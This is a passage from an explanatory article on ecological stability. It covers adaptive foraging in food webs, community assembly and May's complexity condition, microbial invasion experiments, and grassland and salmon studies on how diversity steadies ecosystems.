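| 0.25 | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.025 | 50% | 43% | 5% |
| 0.0025 | 50% | 49% | 43% |

If predators adjust their diet at the fastest rate, each surviving individual of the scarce prey soon faces about a tenth of its earlier risk from each predator. The prey population can then recover, and the predators return to it once it is worth hunting again. At the slowest rate, the risk to each individual barely falls, and the prey may die out before the predators have adjusted. Křivan (2003) found that a predator that switches between prey considerably widens the range of conditions under which two prey species can coexist.

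This harms the second prey. At the fastest rate, its share of the predator's effort rises from 50 to 95 percent within 10 units of time. The predator's average payoff also returns to about 1.44, nearly what it was before the disease. If the predator couldn't switch, its payoff would stay at 0.9 and its numbers would probably fall, which would ease predation on both prey.

### More possible links, but few in use

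Kondoh's simulations measured persistence, which in this kind of work usually means the share of the original species still present after a set time. Without adaptive foragers, complexity reduced persistence, as one would expect from May's result. With enough adaptive foragers, complexity could increase persistence, because a predator with more possible prey has more alternatives when one declines.

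Kondoh tested the adaptation rates in the table and found that webs persisted better the faster their predators adapted. The speed required doesn't seem demanding. Valdovinos and colleagues associate rates above 1 with behavioural changes and slower ones with genetic change, so even Kondoh's fastest predators adapted slowly for animals that can choose what they eat. But the equation doesn't specify how the animals adapt. Kondoh and Ninomiya point out that it fits both natural selection and social learning, since in each case a more successful diet spreads through the population. *Effects of evolutionary changes in prey use* (Kawata, Yamaguchi and Kondoh, 2011) acknowledged that earlier studies had not specified the exact mechanism.

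The result challenges May less than it seems to, because it concerns the links that predators could use. In simulations of ten species, Kondoh and Ninomiya allowed 45 possible feeding links and counted a link as active if a predator gave it more than 1 percent of its effort. In over 99 percent of the persistent webs, only 9 to 17 links were active. May's connectance counts only species that actually affect each other, so the inactive links don't enter his stability condition. Adding possible links gives predators more choice without adding nearly as many active links.

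Valdovinos and colleagues report that persistence fell as the number of species rose, whether or not predators could switch prey. But when modellers removed a species and counted the extinctions that followed, food webs whose predators could switch did better if they had more species.

### Does the result depend on the model?

Ulrich Brose, Richard Williams and Neo Martinez objected in 2003 that Kondoh's webs were unrealistic. Kondoh had linked species at random or in a cascade, and his predators never got full. Brose's team used the more realistic niche model and predators with limited appetites. In their simulations, more possible links made webs less stable even with adaptive foraging.

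Kondoh replied in *Does foraging adaptation create the positive complexity-stability relationship in realistic food-web structure?* (2006) that raising connectance in the niche model also lowers the share of species at the base of the web, which is destabilising in itself. When Kondoh removed this side effect, populations were again more likely to persist in the more complex webs.

That is a good defence of the mechanism, but a weaker defence of the prediction that complex food webs in nature should be more stable. If well-connected natural webs also have fewer species at the base, the prediction has to account for that side effect.

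The effect also depends on the kind of adaptive foraging. *Adaptive foraging does not always lead to more complex food webs* compared two models. In one, predators form a "search image" of the prey they are looking for. This allowed more species to survive when all species had the same parameters, but the effect weakened when the parameters varied. In the other, predators choose which prey to include in their diet, and the researchers found no significant effect. One likely reason is that, in the standard version of diet choice, predators rank prey by the energy they yield per unit of handling time and always take the best kind when they meet it, so they don't switch away from it when it becomes rare.

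Prey can adapt too, and the effect again depends on how they do it. If they have specific defences, which each work against one predator, they lower their guard against a rare predator, which then finds food more easily and recovers. A general defence, which works against every predator, stays up as long as any of them is common. In a 2007 study described by Valdovinos and colleagues, Kondoh found that persistence first rose and then fell as the number of possible links increased under specific defences, but only fell under general ones.

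### Predators that get in each other's way

Predators also eat less when rivals chase them off or make the prey more wary. Mougi (2022), in *Predator interference and complexity–stability in food webs*, modelled this by dividing each predator's consumption rate by

1 + αX + β × (total biomass of competing predators)

where X is the predator's own biomass, α is the strength of interference within a species, and β is its strength between species. If α is zero, β is 2 and each competing species has a biomass of 1, a predator with 5 competitors eats at one-eleventh of its unhindered rate. With 20 competitors, it eats at one forty-first.

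Mougi simulated webs of up to 50 species and measured the chance that every species persisted. This is a hard test for large webs because a single extinction counts as failure. Interference within species made webs more persistent, but adding species still did not. When interference between species was strong (β of about 2 or more) and interference within species was weaker, webs with more species and more links persisted better.

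The reason is that links get weaker as the web gets more complex, which is close to what Suweis and colleagues found for mixtures of mutualism and predation. In May's terms, σ falls faster than √(SC) rises. Mougi checked how much depended on this by giving each predator a fixed amount of interference to divide among its competitors. Interference then had to be stronger to produce a positive relation between complexity and stability, and although adding species could still increase stability, adding links could reduce it. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a predator with twenty rivals is hindered four times as much as one with five, which we can't determine from the simulations.

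### A model with almost every answer

*Evolution of foraging behaviour induces variable complexity-stability relationships in mutualist-exploiter-predator communities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the insects that live on fig trees. A pollinating wasp helps the tree, other wasps exploit the figs without pollinating, a parasitoid wasp attacks the pollinator, and ants eat all of these wasps. Only the ants adapt their diet in the model.

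With four species, the populations cycled at an adaptation rate of 0.08, fluctuated chaotically at 0.28 and returned to simple cycles at 0.48, so faster adaptation did not steadily stabilize them. These rates are not directly comparable with Kondoh's, but the results show that a predator can also adapt at a speed that keeps its prey populations unstable.

In larger communities, the researchers varied connectance, here the share of possible prey that the ants ate. When competition was weak, higher connectance increased persistence in communities of 5 species and reduced it in those of 10 to 20. In communities of 25 to 35, persistence rose and then fell as connectance increased. This pattern was the same at all three rates of adaptation, so the number of species seems to have mattered more than how quickly the ants adapted. When competition was strong, persistence in large communities peaked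 twice as connectance increased if the ants adapted quickly, and showed no clear trend if they adapted slowly.

Wang and colleagues compared these patterns with the food webs that Jacquet's team had analysed. They suggest that the decline matches freshwater webs and the humped pattern matches marine ones. This is weak support, because it assumes that saltier water makes species compete more strongly in the sea.

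### Pollinators that change plants

*Fine tuning the nested structure of pollination networks by adaptive interaction switching* (Nnakenyi, 2019) describes generalist pollinators as constantly changing partners to reach more food. An extra visitor usually benefits a plant, so this switching has different consequences from switching in a food web.

Valdovinos and another group of colleagues modelled adaptive foraging in pollination networks in 2016. Without it, connectance made the networks more stable and nestedness made them less stable. Adaptive foraging reversed both effects. Generalist pollinators moved to plants that few other species visited, where more food was left. Those plants got more pollination, and specialist pollinators had less competition on the popular plants. Flexibility therefore made connectance harmful to stability, the opposite of what Kondoh found for predators.

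*Adaptive rewiring shapes structure and stability in a three-guild herbivore-plant-pollinator network* linked pollinators and herbivores through the plants they share, then let the animals try to change partners 100,000 times in each network. Both groups of animals ended up with more biomass, and extinctions were unlikely. The pollination part also became more nested and more modular than the random network it started from, so at least some of the patterns ecologists see in nature could come from animals looking for food. Because the number of species and links stayed fixed, the study did not test whether complexity helps.

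### When an extinction makes predators switch

A predator that loses its only prey can avoid starvation by eating another species, but this switch can lead to further extinctions. David Gilljam, Alva Curtsdotter and Bo Ebenman studied the effect in natural and computer-generated food webs in *Adaptive rewiring aggravates the effects of species loss in ecosystems* (2015). The first extinction often led to more losses when predators could take new prey. The predators survived in the short term but overexploited the new prey, whose disappearance then harmed other species.

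The earlier example of a predator with two prey shows how this can happen. If the first prey dies out, a predator that keeps half its effort on it loses half its food, and its numbers fall. A switching predator puts all its effort into the second prey and is as well fed as before. The second prey then faces twice the pressure, because the predator population has not shrunk. If the second prey becomes scarce too, the predator has no other prey to switch to, so switching no longer protects the scarce prey.

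*Robustness of rigid and adaptive networks to species loss* reports a similar effect in simulated ecological networks. Early removals caused more secondary extinctions when species could switch resources than when they could not, whether the researchers removed generalists or specialists first. They likened a consumer that moves to a new resource to an invader from within the community.

Yet Valdovinos and colleagues cite several models in which adaptive foraging makes food webs more robust to species loss. The results probably differ because of which prey the predators can switch to and what happens when those prey become scarce. In Kondoh's model, predators shift effort among prey they could already eat and leave those that are no longer worth the effort. Gilljam's team found the worst damage when predators were efficient at exploiting new prey and the prey could not escape predation by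 becoming rare.

Field evidence is more encouraging, though there is little of it. In an experiment reported in *High resilience of seed dispersal webs*, researchers removed the most abundant seed-dispersing ant from three types of Mediterranean habitat. The remaining ants widened their diets and kept dispersing the seeds. But plants benefit when new ants disperse their seeds, so the experiment was not a strong test of overexploitation. *Network rewiring conserves the topology of drought-impaired food webs* (Ma, Kratina and colleagues, 2025) found that freshwater food webs largely kept their structure after drought and attributed this to rewiring. The webs still lost species, so an intact structure does not show that the community escaped damage.

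Flexible predators are most likely to stabilize a food web when they have several plentiful alternatives and switch before any one prey becomes too scarce to recover. They are most likely to spread damage when a loss sends them all to the same few remaining prey, especially if they can still hunt those prey efficiently when few are left. Each extinction leaves fewer alternatives, so a web that copes well with the first loss may do much worse after several.

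## How can large ecosystems arise if random ones fall apart?

Large ecosystems can arise because species arrive over time, and some establish themselves while others die out. The community that remains is a selected set, which can be large and stable even if the full pool of species would be unstable together. In the standard model, however, the survivors still have to meet May's condition.

May took an equilibrium for granted, so his theorem doesn't cover how a community would reach one.

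### Can every species survive?

To find out, one needs equations that determine the abundances themselves, and most researchers use the Lotka–Volterra model. Akjouj, Barbier and colleagues (2022), in *Complex systems in Ecology*, review what happens with many species and random links. If every species has the same growth rate and would settle at an abundance of 1 on its own, the equations are

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ + bᵢ₁x₁ + … + bᵢₛxₛ)

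Here −xᵢ is self-regulation, with d = 1, and bᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. If all species coexist at an equilibrium, every bracket is zero, so

xᵢ = 1 + bᵢ₁x₁ + … + bᵢₛxₛ

This equation doesn't require xᵢ to be positive. If the solution is negative for any species, the equilibrium isn't feasible and the species cannot all coexist.

Suppose the links are random and average zero. The other species have abundances of around 1, so species i has an abundance of about 1 plus the sum of the effects on it. That sum has a standard deviation of about σ√(SC), the same quantity as in May's condition. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a species' abundance falls below zero only when the sum is about two standard deviations below average. This is unlikely for any one species, but in a community of a hundred it is very likely to happen to at least one.

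Dougoud and colleagues worked out the chance that every species has a positive abundance. In large communities it is approximately

Φ(√(d²/(σ²SC) − 1))^S

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed number is less than z standard deviations above its mean. With d = 1, this gives:

| σ√(SC) | 10 species | 100 species | 1,000 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 93% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 33% | Almost 0 |
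| 0.5 | 65% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Every community in the table meets May's condition. The figures are also best-case estimates, because Dougoud and colleagues chose the growth rates most favourable to coexistence. They found the same decline in simulations of competitors, mutualists and food webs, including webs built with the cascade and niche models.

How weak do the links have to be? The lowest of S normally distributed numbers is rarely more than about √(2 ln S) standard deviations below the mean. Bizeul and Najim (2019), in *Positive solutions for large random linear systems*, proved that this sets a sharp threshold in very large communities. All species can coexist if

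σ√(SC) < d / √(2 ln S)

For 100 species, √(2 ln S) is about 3, so the links can be only about a third as strong as May's condition allows. The factor grows slowly, reaching only about 5 for a million species. With 100 species, the threshold isn't sharp, and their approximation gives about an 81 percent chance that all of them coexist at the threshold.

The difference is larger when measured in species. With σ = 0.1 and C = 0.5, May's condition allows 200 species, but the threshold for coexistence is about 30. At 60 species, the chance that all of them coexist is about 2 percent.

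Dougoud and colleagues also proved that in large random communities that meet May's condition, any feasible equilibrium is stable. So as such a community gains species, some should die out well before it reaches May's limit, where the equilibrium becomes unstable.

All species can coexist in a community of any size if links weaken fast enough as the number of species grows. In one version of the model, Dougoud and colleagues let predators get full, which had the same effect. But in unstructured webs with such weak links and favourable growth rates, all species end up almost equally abundant, unlike in most real communities. Abundances varied more in webs built with the niche model.

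### How much can conditions change?

Species that coexist this year may not coexist after a lasting change in climate. In their work on nestedness, Rohr, Saavedra and Bascompte measured how much change a community can take by the range of growth rates at which its species coexist. They called this structural stability. They kept the interactions between species fixed, which makes sense because growth rates depend on things like rainfall and temperature, while the interactions probably change less.

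Take two competitors with growth rates r₁ and r₂, each with a self-effect of −1 and an effect of −a on the other. Their equilibrium abundances are

x₁ = (r₁ − a·r₂) / (1 − a²)

x₂ = (r₂ − a·r₁) / (1 − a²)

If a is below 1, both are positive when the ratio r₁/r₂ lies between a and 1/a. One can draw r₁ and r₂ as the two axes of a graph and measure what share of the directions between the axes allows coexistence:

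| a | Ratios r₁/r₂ that allow coexistence | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 5 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 7% |

Whenever the two species coexist here, their equilibrium is locally stable, but local stability doesn't measure how large a change in growth rates they can both survive. A lasting 12 percent rise in one species' growth rate would eliminate the other if a = 0.9, but both would survive if a = 0.5.

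The range tends to shrink as species are added. Dougoud and colleagues describe later work by Grilli and others, which found that it will eventually vanish unless the average interaction is weak enough.

### Adding species one at a time

If a random set of 200 species almost never coexists, a community of 200 must form some other way. Post and Pimm (1983) and Law and Morton (1996) studied models in which communities assemble gradually. A new species arrives in small numbers. If it can grow, it spreads until the community settles again, possibly after some of the earlier species have died out. Then the next one arrives.

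Whether a newcomer can grow depends on its invasion growth rate, which is its growth rate while it is still too rare to affect anyone:

1 + bᵢ₁x₁ + … + bᵢₛxₛ

where the abundances are those of the residents. Suppose two residents, A and B, compete with a strength of 0.5 each way. Both settle at 0.67. Species C arrives and suffers an effect of −0.6 from each of them, so its invasion growth rate is 1 − 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.2, and it spreads. C has an effect of −0.3 on A but −1.5 on B:

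| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before C arrives | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| After the community settles | 0.85 | 0 | 0.49 |

B dies out, and it can't return because its invasion growth rate is now −0.16. The strongest interaction, C's effect on B, disappears with it. Assembly makes a community less random in this way because species that are badly harmed by the others tend to die out, which removes their interactions too.

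The process can end at an equilibrium that no species left in the pool can invade, which Akjouj and colleagues call uninvadable. They show that large random communities have exactly one such equilibrium if σ√(SC) is below about 0.71, again with d = 1. The community then reaches it from any starting abundances, provided every species is present at first, and simulations suggest this holds for values up to at least 1. The order in which species arrive makes no lasting difference in these communities, as long as species that fail can try again later.

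### How many species remain?

Bunin (2016), in *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities*, calculated what such a community looks like. He imagined adding a species to a large community and worked out the chance that it would survive and how abundant it would become. Since the new species is no different from the rest of the pool, the same probabilities must apply to every species in the pool, which gives solvable equations.

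With the earlier values of σ = 0.1 and C = 0.5, and mostly competitive interactions, Bunin's equations give:

| Species in the pool | σ√(SC) for the pool | Survivors | σ√(SC) for the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 48 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 85 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 136 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 1.41 | 200 | 1.00 |

A pool of 400 species, twice as many as May's condition allows, can shrink to a stable community of nearly 200. Species drawn at random rarely all coexist when there are more than about 30. Assembly therefore makes much larger communities possible, but the number of survivors in a stable state doesn't exceed May's limit. Still larger communities need something else, such as weaker links or the arrangements described in earlier sections.

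The surviving species compete less strongly and benefit each other more than species in the pool do on average, and species that could reach higher abundances on their own are more likely to survive. But Bunin found that these differences alone don't explain why the survivors coexist. When he replaced their interactions with new random ones, some species died out. Matching the weaker average competition made almost no difference, and matching the correlations between interactions helped in some cases. For almost all the species to persist, he also had to match the relation between interactions and abundances, in which abundant species tend to compete less with each other.

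Comparing only the average and spread of this community's interactions with those of the pool would miss most of what lets its species coexist. Bunin derived these patterns without requiring the equilibrium to be stable. They follow from the surviving species having positive abundances and the excluded species being unable to invade.

### From one stable state to many

Physicists call qualitatively different kinds of behaviour phases, as with ice and water. For competing species with independent random effects and d = 1, the results so far fit together like this:

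| σ√(SC) for the pool | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 1/√(2 ln S) | All species coexist at one stable state |
| From there to about 1.41 | Some species die out and the rest reach one stable state |
| Above about 1.41 | There are several possible outcomes, or the populations never settle |

Bunin counts the first two rows as one phase because both have a single stable state. In the phase above 1.41, the outcome can depend on which species arrived first. His theory also has a phase in which abundances grow without limit, but he thinks the equations probably no longer apply there.

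*Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems* (2019) illustrates the change with simulations of 100 species. The species always reached the same equilibrium when σ√(SC) was 1, but at 2 they were in the phase with several possible outcomes, where chaotic fluctuations are typical. *Interaction networks in persistent Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) reports the same kinds of phases in networks where some species have many more partners than others, so the phases don't require every species to interact with every other.

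These models treat a community as one well-mixed place. Baron and Galla (2020), in *Dispersal-induced instability in complex ecosystems*, let predators and prey spread through space. Without this movement, their simulated community lost some species and then stabilized. When predators spread much faster than prey, its populations fluctuated erratically, even though the interactions were the same. A possible explanation is that a local surge of prey feeds more predators, but many of those predators leave before they can bring the prey under control. A community that survives assembly in one place may therefore still be unstable across a landscape.

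### Bacteria in the laboratory

In 2022 Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT tested the phases with bacteria. They built communities of 2 to 48 species and strengthened the interactions by giving the bacteria more food (MIT News, *What drives ecosystems to instability?*). More food lets populations grow larger and change their environment more, for example by making it more acidic.

With few species and weak interactions, all the species coexisted. When the researchers increased the number of species or the strength of the interactions, some species died out while the others stayed steady. With further increases, the populations began to fluctuate persistently. The theory predicts this order.

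Extra food may change more than the strength of interactions, so adding species gives clearer evidence. Bunin's phases depend on the strength of interactions, their average effect, and how the effects two species have on each other are correlated. MIT News therefore oversimplifies when it reports that only strength matters under this theory, and not whether interactions are predatory, competitive or cooperative. The bacteria mostly competed, so we can't learn much from the experiment about other kinds of interaction.

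The fluctuating communities lost some species, but they tended to keep a larger share than the stable ones did. Losing a stable equilibrium therefore didn't lead to collapse, and it may have helped more species persist.

Lechon Alonso et al. (2026) find instead that any feasible equilibrium of a large competitive community is stable, even after extinctions have reduced the species pool, so lasting oscillations or chaos are unlikely. They consider this consistent with experiments. The communities that fluctuated at MIT may have been too small for this result to apply. But Bunin's theory is also about large communities, so the two theories probably differ in what they assume about the strength of interactions.

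### Which communities can newcomers invade?

Hu, Barbier and colleagues at the same laboratory then tested invasions in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (2025). They assembled 17 communities, each from a pool of 20 species drawn from a library of 80 kinds of bacteria from soil, leaves and river water. Every day they diluted each community thirtyfold in fresh, rich medium and added a few cells of every species in its pool. On day 6 they introduced a species from outside the pool, and on day 12 they checked whether it made up at least 0.08 percent of the community. They repeated this with seven to nine different invaders per community.

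Invaders succeeded more often in the richer communities, contrary to what Elton would have expected. They succeeded in 13 percent of attempts where six to nine species had survived and in 3 percent where two to five had. The reason seems to be that eight of the 17 communities were fluctuating, and these had about twice as many species as the stable ones. Invaders succeeded in 8 of 61 attempts against fluctuating communities and in 1 of 60 against stable ones. With only nine successes, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The researchers also classified communities as fluctuating or stable using total biomass on days 4 to 6, which is a short time to establish that fluctuations persist.

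The results changed when they varied the food and the size of the pool:

| Species in the pool | Food | Successful invasions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Low | 85% |
| 20 | Low | 56% |
| 20 | High | 7% |

At the same food level, communities assembled from a larger pool were harder to invade, which is closer to what Elton had in mind. So more diverse communities can be more or less resistant to invasion, depending on why they are more diverse.

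The share of the original pool that had survived predicted an invader's success better than the number of species did (correlation 0.77). Bunin's method suggests that this is because an invader drawn from the same library is much like one more species from the pool, so it should have about the same chance of surviving as the others had. How fast an invader grew alone did not predict its success. The fastest-growing one succeeded in only 2 of 37 attempts.

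When food was plentiful, invaders succeeded less often than expected from the share of species that survived. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a priority effect, in which established species keep out some newcomers that could have survived if they had arrived earlier. In their simulations, this happened when communities had alternative stable states or regular cycles, but hardly at all when the fluctuations were chaotic.

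The few invaders that got into the strongly interacting communities also changed them more. Total biomass changed by a factor of 2.9 on average, compared with 1.15 in the weakly interacting ones, and the set of surviving species changed by 53 percent rather than 39 percent. Ives and Carpenter's simulations of richer communities had similarly shown fewer successful invasions but more damage from each.

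## Are more diverse ecosystems steadier in experiments?

Usually they are, if "steadier" means that the total amount of living matter varies less from year to year. In a ten-year experiment in Minnesota, grassland plots planted with 16 species were about 70 percent steadier than plots planted with one. But each species fluctuated more when it grew among many others. Diverse communities have also sometimes withstood drought or warming no better than simple ones.

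Most of these experiments vary the number of competing plant or microbe species without controlling connectance or interaction strength, so they test Elton's belief in the benefits of diversity more directly than they test May's condition.

### A drought in Minnesota

For two decades after May's paper, many ecologists doubted that diversity had much to do with stability. A drought helped revive the idea.

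David Tilman was studying 207 grassland plots at Cedar Creek, a research reserve in Minnesota, when the area had its worst drought in 50 years in 1987 and 1988. The plots had received nitrogen fertiliser at different rates, which left them with different numbers of plant species. *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands* (Tilman and Downing, 1994) compared each plot's plant biomass during the drought with its biomass just before. Plots with more species lost a smaller share of their biomass. An extra species made more difference in a plot with few species than in one that already had many.

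The fertiliser made this hard to interpret, because it changed which species grew in a plot as well as how many. If the plants that do well on extra nitrogen also need more water, a fertilised plot will suffer in a drought however many species it has. Tilman, Isbell and Cowles (2014), in *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Functioning*, report that Michael Huston raised this objection in 1997 and called such side effects "hidden treatments".

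Tilman first answered with statistics. In *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity* (Tilman, 1999), he reported that the benefit of diversity remained after controlling for up to 20 other variables, and that diverse plots were also steadier in years without a drought. But he accepted that other explanations were always possible, because nobody had set the number of species directly.

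### Planting the plots from scratch

In *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) set diversity directly by sowing 168 plots, each 9 metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 perennial species. They drew the species for each plot at random from a list of 18 and sowed the same weight of seed in every plot. They weeded three or four times a year to maintain the treatments, and each August from 1996 to 2005 they clipped, dried and weighed strips of vegetation.

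The random draw answers Huston's objection about fertiliser. At each level of diversity, every species was equally likely to be included, so plots at different levels differed in how many species they had but not, on average, in which kinds.

Rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold over the decade. The researchers measured a plot's steadiness as its mean biomass divided by the standard deviation across years, after removing any long-term trend. By this measure, the 16-species plots were about 70 percent steadier than the single-species plots. If a single-species plot's biomass typically varies from its mean by 30 percent, the biomass of a plot that is 70 percent steadier varies by about 18 percent.

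The kind of species mattered too. Plots with more root mass were steadier, probably because roots store nutrients and energy for bad years, and plots with legumes were less steady. The number of species still had a clear effect after the researchers controlled for root mass and legumes.

This is strong evidence that diversity itself can steady a grassland's total growth. It doesn't show what will happen when a natural grassland loses species, because species don't disappear at random. If those most sensitive to drought disappear first, the ones that remain might be fairly steady.

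The result holds beyond one field in Minnesota. Across 46 experiments that varied grassland diversity, unusually wet or dry periods changed productivity by about half in communities with one or two species and by about a quarter in communities with 16 to 32 species. Diversity seems to help mainly by making communities more resistant to these disturbances. Chen and colleagues likewise found that steadiness over time at their 55 grassland sites was associated with resistance to dry and wet seasons, but not with recovery afterwards.

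### Why a total is steadier than its parts

Part of the explanation is that when the parts of a total do not all rise and fall together, some of their ups and downs cancel out, as in a portfolio of shares. Ecologists call this the portfolio effect.

Take S equal parts, each of which varies over time with variance v. Let ρ now be the correlation between the fluctuations of any two parts. It is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they move independently. Their covariance is then ρv. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, which gives

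Sv + S(S − 1)ρv

To get the variance of the mean, divide by S²:

v(1/S + (1 − 1/S)ρ)

The first term shrinks as parts are added, but the second approaches ρv. This table gives the standard deviation of the mean as a percentage of the standard deviation of one part:

| Correlation ρ | 2 parts | 10 parts | 100 parts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 53% | 46% | 45% |
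| 0.5 | 87% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Ten independent parts cut the fluctuations by about two-thirds. At a correlation of 0.5, ten parts cut them by only a quarter, and no number of parts can bring them below 71 percent of their original size, a level that two independent parts reach. Adding parts cannot remove the fluctuations that all of them share, such as the effect of a drought that harms every species.

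Correlations can also be negative. The total of two species with a correlation of −0.8 is as steady as the total of ten independent species. But the species in a large group can't all have strongly negative correlations with each other, because if A moves against B and B moves against C, A and C tend to move together. For ten species, the average correlation can't be lower than −1/9.

### Is it only arithmetic?

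In 1998 Daniel Doak and colleagues argued that this kind of averaging could explain the Cedar Creek result without any special interaction between species. Some steadying of the total would then be statistically inevitable, much as the average of ten dice rolls varies less than a single roll.

Tilman replied that it isn't inevitable, because a species in a mixture is usually rarer than it would be alone, and its fluctuations may not shrink in proportion. He described this with a power law,

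variance = c × (mean biomass)^z

where c is a constant. If z is 2, a species that is ten times rarer fluctuates by a tenth as much, as the formula for the mean assumes. If z is 1, its standard deviation falls only to about a third, so relative to its own mean it fluctuates three times as much as before.

Suppose S independent species share a fixed total biomass equally. Each then has a variance proportional to 1/S^z, and their sum has a variance proportional to S^(1 − z). Compared with one species growing alone, the total is steadier by a factor of S^((z − 1)/2), while the steadiness of each species is multiplied by S^(z/2 − 1). For 16 species this gives:

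| z | Steadiness of the total | Steadiness of each species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

At z = 1, adding species doesn't steady the total. Tilman noted that some simple models of a fluctuating population give z = 1, so whether averaging works depends on how populations behave. In practice, averaging usually should work, because measured values of z tend to be higher than 1. The fertilised plots at Cedar Creek had values of about 1.2 to 1.4, and values from insect records in the United Kingdom averaged 1.5 for moths and 1.8 for aphids.

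In the planted plots, z was 1.6. For that value, the table predicts that 16 species should be 2.3 times as steady as one, but in the experiment they were about 1.7 times as steady. The comparison is rough, though a shortfall is expected because real species are not equally abundant and a good year for one is often a good year for others.

The planted plots with 16 species also averaged 180 percent more biomass than those with one, a difference not shown in the table. Ecologists call this overyielding. A higher mean makes a plot steadier relative to that mean unless its fluctuations grow by at least the same proportion.

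Tilman had also expected competition to make diverse plots steadier. If one species declines in a drought, its competitors have more water and space and may partly replace it. During the 1988 drought, some species became more abundant than they had ever been. But this compensation can explain why diverse plots are steadier only if it is stronger in plots with more species. That was true in only one of the four fertilised fields, and in the planted plots the compensation didn't depend on the number of species.

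Tilman himself concluded that averaging did more than compensation to make the diverse plots steadier, so Doak's team was largely right about the cause. The benefit is still real for someone who grows hay, and averaging works only because the species don't all respond to the weather in the same way.

### Diversity as insurance

Under the insurance hypothesis, diverse ecosystems are steadier because their species respond differently to a changing environment. Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau modelled such an ecosystem in 1999. In their model, having more species reduced the variation in productivity over time and could also raise average productivity.

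Growing two species together can make a field's yield steadier and can also raise its average. Suppose one grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 4 in a dry year, while another does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally common, either grass alone averages 7 tonnes. If each always occupies half the field, the field still averages 7 tonnes but yields the same amount every year. If the better-suited grass takes over the whole field each year, the field always yields 10 tonnes.

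Diversity insures an ecosystem only if its species respond differently to changing conditions, which ecologists call response diversity. Ten more grasses that all prefer wet years would not help a field in a dry one. *Combining field experiments and predictive models*, a study of how to protect intensive pastures from climate change, treats response diversity as a condition for insurance. No species has to do well in a bad year, however. In *Biodiversity as insurance*, Loreau, Barbier and colleagues describe the prediction as other species at least partly offsetting a decline, either by increasing or by declining more smoothly.

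Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, made the point mathematically. They modelled competing species that were identical except for the timing of their responses to the environment. The variation that the environment causes in the total then depends on

1/S + (1 − 1/S)ρ

where ρ is the average correlation between the species' responses. This is the same expression as in the portfolio formula, but it describes how the weather affects each species' growth, before competition changes the abundances.

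The strength of competition does not affect this part of the result. Stronger competition often makes one species rise as another falls, but it also makes each species fluctuate more, and these effects cancel out in the total. Competition also lowers total biomass, which leaves the community more exposed to chance births and deaths. Loreau and de Mazancourt therefore concluded that competition generally destabilises the total, contrary to the idea that it helps species compensate for one another.

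The cancellation is exact only when the species are otherwise identical and stay near equilibrium. When species differ in more ways, their different response speeds can also steady the total. But the model reveals a weakness in Tilman's method of comparing variances with covariances. Competition affects both, so we can't identify the mechanism from their sizes.

Fertiliser experiments provide some evidence that stability depends on how species respond to change, separately from how many species there are. In natural grasslands, communities with more species tend to have steadier biomass, and their species tend to be less synchronised. Adding nutrients weakened this benefit because productivity varied more and the species in diverse communities became more synchronised, not because species were lost.

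### Salmon that don't all fail together

A portfolio can also consist of populations of a single species. Bristol Bay in Alaska has several hundred distinct populations of sockeye salmon. The fish return to spawn in the lakes, rivers and tributaries where they were born, and Scientific American explains that the variety of these habitats produces differences between the populations. A bad year for one population may be a good year for another.

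In 2010 Daniel Schindler and colleagues used five decades of records to estimate how much the variety among Bristol Bay's salmon populations steadies the total number of returning fish. They found that if the bay had a single uniform population, the total would vary 2.2 times as much and the fishery would have to close ten times as often.

These figures also show that the populations do not vary independently. A hundred independent populations of equal size would reduce the variation tenfold, while a reduction of 2.2 times corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, adding more populations would bring very little, and keeping the existing ones from becoming more alike would matter more.

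Salmon populations elsewhere may buffer one another less because they have become more synchronised. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) compared Bristol Bay with the Snake River basin in the northwestern United States, where people have altered the rivers much more. Over 40 years, more than 90 percent of the Snake River's Chinook populations became more synchronised with one another, while those in Bristol Bay showed no general change. Hatcheries expanded in the Snake River basin over the same period. Fish from similar hatcheries could plausibly respond alike, but the timing alone doesn't show whether hatcheries or other changes in the basin were responsible. *Weakened portfolio effects in California's recently collapsed Central Valley fall-run Chinook salmon* (Carlson and Satterthwaite, 2010) also found that populations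 there buffered one another less than they had before.

### When diversity doesn't help

Ives and Carpenter's 2007 survey covered 52 studies that reported 59 relationships between diversity and stability. Diversity increased stability in 69 percent of these relationships and reduced it in 14 percent. However, the relationships were based on different definitions of stability, and Ives and Carpenter had found in their own model that the choice of definition can reverse the answer.

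In an early drought experiment, for example, Andrea Pfisterer and Bernhard Schmid kept rain off planted grassland for eight weeks and reported in 2002 that diversity had reduced resistance to drought. As Tilman, Reich and Knops point out, the diverse plots lost the same proportion of their biomass as the others, but more in absolute terms because they started with more. The diverse plots had also been steadier over the four years before the drought.

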